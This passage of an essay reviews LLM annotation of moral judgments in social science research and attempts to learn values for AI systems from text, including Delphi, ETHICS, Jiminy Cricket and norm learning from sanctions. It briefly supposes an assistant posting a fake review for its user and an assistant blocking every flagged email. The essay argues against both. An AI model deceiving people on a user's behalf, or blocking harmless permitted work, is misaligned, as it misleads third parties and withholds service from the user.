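The strongest objection to the study is that it treats human labels as the truth. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, one of them on moral rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the students' agreement was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

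People and models also disagreed about the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

This is good evidence that not every difference from a human label is a machine error, but it does not refute Baumann and colleagues. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the wrong conclusions they found. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts and did not test how often the models' labels would change a study's conclusion.

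One proposal for texts that remain ambiguous is to report a range. If 200 of 1,000 texts clearly condemn an action, 700 clearly do not and 100 could go either way, the share that condemns it is between 20% and 30%. To find the ambiguous texts in a large corpus, a researcher can look for those on which several models disagree, then check a random sample by hand.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). The other was how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time). They tried 11 setups and counted a false result when the answer was at least 3 points too high.

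Thomas and colleagues found 23 false results on the reviews and 44 on the food diaries. The same setup usually did not produce a false result with the next model released (17 of the 23 cases and 32 of the 44). They therefore suggest that researchers publish their full plan in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The typical wait for such a model was about 10 days.

The diary evidence is weaker than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false results would fail to repeat by chance alone, close to the 73% observed. At the usual significance threshold of about 59%, hardly any setup gave a false result. On the reviews, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged at most 2%. Newer models therefore seem less prone to these particular errors, but results from two simple tasks don't establish how they would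 do on the 37 tasks that Baumann and colleagues used.

Thomas and colleagues also point out that DSL and similar corrections do not stop a researcher from trying many setups and reporting the best result. Labelling more texts does not reduce the error caused by the choice of model and prompt. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as the data grow, because they narrow while this error stays the same size.

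### What to check and report before publishing

Published work often omits basic checks. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers from leading journals that used language models for 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, and for 29 the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One project compared the model's labels with human labels on 50 of 68,000 posts. If a judgment appears in 2% of posts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no examples.

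A study that counts normative judgments should complete these checks before publication:

1. **Define the judgment.** Publish the full coding instructions, with examples of what to include and exclude.
2. **Fix the plan in advance.** Register the hypotheses, models, prompts and statistical tests before labelling the full corpus.
3. **Code a random sample by hand.** Report how the researchers drew it, who coded it, and how well they agreed after allowing for chance.
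4. **Check whole records.** Report the share that are right in every field, as well as the accuracy of each field.
5. **Compare error rates between groups.** Give the false negative and false positive rates separately for each period, platform or group in the comparison, with the number of cases behind each rate.
6. **Correct the totals.** Publish the raw and corrected figures side by side, with confidence intervals for both.
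7. **Try other reasonable setups.** Repeat the analysis with several models and prompts, and report all the results, including those that contradict the main finding.
8. **Test for confusion with sentiment.** Run the method on angry or joyful texts that judge nobody, and count how many it flags.
9. **Account for missing answers.** State how many texts the model refused to label, since refusals may be concentrated among the most heated judgments.
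10. **Make the work repeatable.** Release the exact prompts, model versions, settings, dates and rules for turning replies into labels, along with the human and machine labels where privacy and copyright allow.

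## Using extracted judgments as values for AI systems

A corrected count shows how many people condemn an action, and some researchers want to use such findings to guide what AI systems do. An assistant that books travel or answers email has to make many choices that its developers never listed, and people have written down their reactions to many similar choices.

### Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued several times that records of human activity contain evidence of what people prefer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the record of books, films and broadcasts as almost entirely about "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". He adds that even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley give some insight into people's preferences.

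An essay for Edge explains that the record of human behavior is useful because it covers both our actions and our attitudes to them. Actions alone would not show whether people were following a duty or a habit. The essay compares this to customary international law, which looks at what states usually do when they act from a sense of obligation.

The written record includes propaganda, fiction and politicians' statements, so Russell would have a machine treat each statement as a move in a game and consider why somebody made it, rather than believe everything it reads. He made the same case in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He conceded in the discussion afterwards, according to a transcript on VoiceTube, that books are very biased evidence because they mostly concern kings, princes and elite white men.

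Russell also doesn't want machines to copy what people do. In the talk, he imagines a passport official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling. The machine should learn that the official wants his children educated, and help with that, without learning to take bribes. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says it is a misunderstanding to think the goal is to give machines "ethics" or "moral values". He wants them to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain. Most systems that researchers have built from text do a simpler task, labeling actions as right or wrong.

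### From a children's comic to game agents

One early attempt used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so each example is already labeled as good or bad behavior. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the two names with pronouns, trained classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

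| Who or what labelled the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on the strip | 90.8% |
| Twenty people | 81.8% |
| A network designed for sentiment analysis, trained on the strip | 75.4% |
| BERT without that training | 61.4% |

The classifier matched the strip's judgments more often than people did, but this doesn't show that it was better at telling right from wrong. It had been trained on about 700 sentences from the same source. The people were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which mixes up what is common with what is approved of.

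Frazier and colleagues report that the classifier also worked adequately on plots from a 1928 handbook for writers and on summaries of science fiction. The researchers dropped about 40% of the items in these tests because the people labelling them disagreed, so only fairly clear cases remained. They had already cut the handbook from 1,462 plots to 900, mainly to remove racist and misogynistic ones. That decision was sensible, but it relied on the researchers' own values, and a program that learned its values from the handbook would have had no reason to make it.

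ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is much larger, with more than 130,000 examples. It tests whether a model can predict judgments about justice, duties, virtues, overall well-being and everyday morality. The scenarios are meant to be clear-cut, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, so a high score does not show how a model handles cases that divide people.

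Text adventure games offer a harmless place to test whether such a classifier can steer behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues built Jiminy Cricket (2021) from 25 of these games, and marked which actions in them were morally good or bad. Many of the games reward theft or violence. The researchers gave the game-playing agent an artificial conscience, a classifier trained on ETHICS, which works as follows:

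1. The agent estimates how much each possible action will help its score.
2. The classifier estimates the probability that the action is wrong.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the program subtracts a large penalty from the agent's estimate.
4. The agent chooses using the adjusted estimates.

Suppose that stealing a sleeping traveller's lamp is worth 8 points and buying one is worth 5. A penalty of 10 for stealing lowers the theft's value to −2, so the agent buys the lamp. In the experiments, agents with the conscience behaved less immorally and did no worse at the games.

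GALAD (2022), by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues, instead narrows the set of actions the agent considers. It gets its information about values from Delphi, a model trained to predict moral judgments. Compared with earlier methods, GALAD reduced harmful actions by 25% and improved performance in the games by 4%. In both projects, people had decided in advance which actions counted as harmful. The results therefore show that one set of human labels can steer an agent toward behaviour that is acceptable under another set, but not that either set is right.

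### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known system of this kind. A user types in a situation, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "It's good". Its developers put a demonstration online in October 2021, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent it more than four million queries.

A journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes training Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgments from four existing datasets.

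| Source | Judgments | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday scenarios |

Nearly nine-tenths of Delphi's training material comes from the rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote for Social Chemistry. A program also generated more examples from existing ones. For instance, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and Delphi was trained to agree with the first and reject the second.

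On 1,000 examples that Delphi had not seen, crowd workers accepted 92.8% of its answers. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when given 30 worked examples, and GPT-4 later scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of data, and crowd workers both supplied the training judgments and graded the answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they too focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios.

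Delphi could take some context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But it also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as one example of an unusual query that exposes such mistakes.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use on people, wording each item in several ways. Some of the answers contradicted each other. Delphi disagreed both that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to the traditions of society and that such an action "may be wrong". It agreed with all ten versions of an item saying that following scripture makes an action right, but scored only 3.5 out of 10 on a similar item about religious tradition.

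Delphi also often labelled breaches of convention as moral wrongs. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of people breaking conventions, such as a man who puts ketchup all over a Caesar salad, and it labelled 11 of them wrong. People in an earlier study had rated this sort of behaviour 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

A small change of wording also affected Delphi's results when Jiang and colleagues tested it for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

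This result may be due as much to the question's wording as to Delphi. "Have the right" can mean that people are entitled to something or that the law allows it, and homeless people and North Koreans are in fact often denied their rights. Jiang and colleagues accept that the answers reflect a tension between the world as it is and as it should be. A model trained on text learns from both kinds of statement, and its one-line verdicts do not show which kind they are.

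### Does Delphi describe morality or prescribe it?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, not just to its mistakes. Their argument starts from how such a model learns. Training adjusts the model to minimise this quantity:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *s*ₙ is a description of a situation, *j*ₙ is the judgment a person wrote about it, and *p* is the probability the model gives that judgment. If 70% of annotators would call an action wrong, the best possible model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7. The formula does not reward the model for being right when the annotators are mistaken. Talat and colleagues conclude that even a perfect model can only imitate a particular population at a particular time.

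They then argue that when a system responds to a situation with "It's wrong," it is making a moral judgment about how things ought to be, not describing anyone's views. If the aim were only to describe people's views, researchers should compare the system with surveys and other established methods. Describing views and guiding action also require different data. Conflicting opinions are valuable in a description of what people think, but they make a guide to action contradict itself.

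Averaging people's moral judgments does not make the result correct. Talat and colleagues mention a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. The ox had a true weight that someone could measure, but moral questions have no such measurement. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained there could learn it as common sense. Societies have changed such views through argument, but a model that issues verdicts gives people no one to argue with. It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad verdict, because the crowd workers never saw the situation being judged and the model cannot be held responsible.

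Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgments and does not prescribe a "moral truth". They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular participants thought, without necessarily endorsing it, and state that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide for anyone's decisions. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that it gives researchers less room to impose their own values than writing down a few principles would.

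Delphi's developers are right that predicting a judgment does not require agreeing with it. Someone can predict how a jury will vote and still think the verdict unjust. Talat and colleagues therefore go too far in holding that such output is normative whatever its context. But Delphi's format undermines this defence, because it answers "It's wrong" without attributing the judgment to anyone. An answer such as "most of the American crowd workers who labelled our data would call this wrong" would plainly have been a description. Adding this attribution would have been easy and would have removed much of the confusion.

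Once a program acts on a model's predicted moral judgments, they work as prescriptions, whatever the developers intended. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive continuation of a story, and GALAD used it to restrict an agent's actions.

### From "people write that A is wrong" to "the system should avoid A"

The reasoning behind these systems becomes easier to check when each step is written out:

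1. Many people write that A is wrong.
2. People in general believe that A is wrong.
3. A is wrong.
4. The AI system should avoid A.

The move from 1 to 2 can fail because of reporting bias, and because people use moral language to persuade. A manufacturer that calls cheap imports "unfair" may care only about its sales. If a system treats every such appeal as sincere, anyone who wants to change the system's behaviour has a reason to publish more of them.

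People may also sincerely profess a value that they don't live by. Many who condemn reading a partner's messages have done it. An assistant could follow what they say or what they do, but neither is obviously the better guide to what they value, since behaviour can mislead too. In his TED talk, Russell points out that the Go champion Lee Sedol made a move that lost him a game, which does not mean that he wanted to lose. Likewise, someone who reads a partner's messages may have given in to jealousy and regretted it.

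A judgment attributed to "people in general" can also hide a large minority's disagreement. An early version of Delphi responded to "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal in all or most, so either answer presents one side's view as everyone's. They found that Delphi's answers mostly resembled the outlook of young, liberal, educated Westerners, who probably did most of the labelling. Models also make errors about other cultures, which makes the problem worse for users outside the West.

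Reporting percentages instead of a verdict would be more honest, but it doesn't settle what a machine should do. Fraser and colleagues mention a large survey in which most people preferred a self-driving car to hit business executives rather than homeless people, and overweight people rather than athletes. An accurate report of those preferences is useful to psychologists, but hardly anyone would want a car to act on them.

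That example already concerns the move from 2 to 3, where the is-ought problem arises. The move needs an added moral premise, such as "whatever most people condemn is wrong". This premise is hard to accept because it implies that opponents of slavery were mistaken wherever most people supported it, and became right only once most people agreed with them.

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson develop this objection in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They argue that copying values from data is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", and that ethical principles need a justification of their own. In their hybrid approach, a principle determines what has to be true for an action to be ethical, and data from observation determine whether it is true.

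One proposed principle requires that the reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose an assistant considers posting a fake review to earn its user a discount. If everybody who wanted a discount did this, shops would stop trusting reviews and the discounts would disappear, so the plan fails the test. Data can help predict how shops would react, but the test itself does not come from data. People would still disagree if AI systems relied on such principles, because they also dispute which principles are justified and how to describe the reasons for an action.

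Delphi's developers needed a standard from outside their data. They could call its answers about poor people biased only because they assumed that everyone should have all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They accept the need for an outside standard in principle, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics should work "from both ends" by adjusting common judgments and general principles to fit each other.

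A hybrid version of Delphi breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public demonstration but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The improvement is modest, but people can see which rule or verdict led to the system's answer and dispute it.

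The move from 3 to 4 can also fail, though it seems the safest. Lying is usually wrong, but a novelist's assistant has to write dialogue for liars. Sometimes every option is wrong, as when an assistant must either tell a user's secret or let the user's friend come to harm. An instruction to avoid wrong actions doesn't settle what to do then. The system needs a comparison of the two wrongs in that case, which a list of condemned actions doesn't provide.

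### Text as fallible evidence

The written record is still useful despite these gaps, because judgments in text are evidence about how people are likely to react. Considerate people use such evidence regularly. Someone who moves abroad, for example, may read about local manners to avoid giving offence, without accepting every custom as right.

An AI system can use written judgments to flag likely objections. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 emails an assistant drafts would upset the recipient, and that a checker trained on written judgments flags 80% of these (40 emails) and 10% of the rest (95 emails).

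| | Would upset the recipient | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30% of the flags are correct, which is too few to justify blocking emails but enough to justify checking with the user. If the assistant blocked every flagged email, it would stop 95 harmless ones along with 40 that would upset someone. It could instead tell the user, "Some people might find it rude to announce a colleague's pregnancy for her", and the user could decide in a few seconds whether to send the email.

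Such a warning fits Russell's proposal better than Delphi's verdicts do, because he wants machines to remain unsure about people's preferences and to ask before doing anything serious. It also avoids some objections from Talat and colleagues, who prefer models that help people decide to models that decide for them. The warning should identify who is likely to object and, if possible, why. It should also mention any sizeable minority, since the recipient may belong to it.

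This kind of checker still misses norms that people rarely write down, and norms that are new or specific to one small group. Most of the 10 upsetting emails it failed to flag might break an unwritten rule of the user's office.

### Learning norms from sanctions

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, propose that AI agents should learn norms the way a newcomer to an office usually learns its unwritten rules, by noticing what makes colleagues go quiet. They define normative competence as the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. They argue that training on text cannot provide this ability, because norms are too numerous, differ too much between groups and change too fast. Many norms are also arbitrary, like dress codes, so an agent could not deduce them from general principles.

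To test existing models, the researchers invented 48 norms that were unlikely to appear in any training text. One required answers of more than 400 words, and another replaced "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The experiment worked like this:

1. Two agents that know the norm, and a newcomer that does not, each answer a difficult exam question.
2. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the other two share their reasoning with it.
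3. If the message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response."
4. The newcomer revises its answer, and the process continues with new questions.

In some rounds the newcomer only watched the others. It had a good reason to learn the norm, because seeing their reasoning made its answers more accurate.

Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates failed to learn, and their accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, even when a version of Claude Sonnet was given the record. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate "normative module", which edits the newcomer's message to fit the norm before sending it. They tried four designs. One copied the style of accepted messages, one first wrote down a guess at the rule, one modelled what the other agents believed, and one compared accepted messages with rejected ones. All four helped considerably, but the results varied with the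 type of norm and the model the module used.

The modules also copied too much. In a further test, the community enforced the use of one symbol. Its members also habitually used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", with no penalty for leaving them out. One module nevertheless concluded that every message must contain all four. Modules that followed the real norm better tended to copy more of the irrelevant habits, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Children also imitate pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues point out that children do so less when the action has a drawback or another explanation.

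This failure is an instance of the old confusion between what people commonly do and what they require of each other. Sanctions should help separate the two, since a community punishes only violations of its norms. They could also close some of the gaps between text and a community's real norms by revealing unwritten norms and showing which professed values people enforce.

Norms learned from sanctions can still differ from what is right. A workplace may shun employees who report fraud as consistently as it shuns rude ones, and an agent that learned perfectly from those sanctions would learn to keep quiet about fraud. Wynn and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using norms with no moral content.

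Their setting was also much simpler than an office. Every violation received the same immediate response, whereas in an office, a colleague may be silent because they are offended, busy or tired. The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a stronger one might need less help. But the modules could use more powerful models, and even those often failed to distinguish rules from habits.
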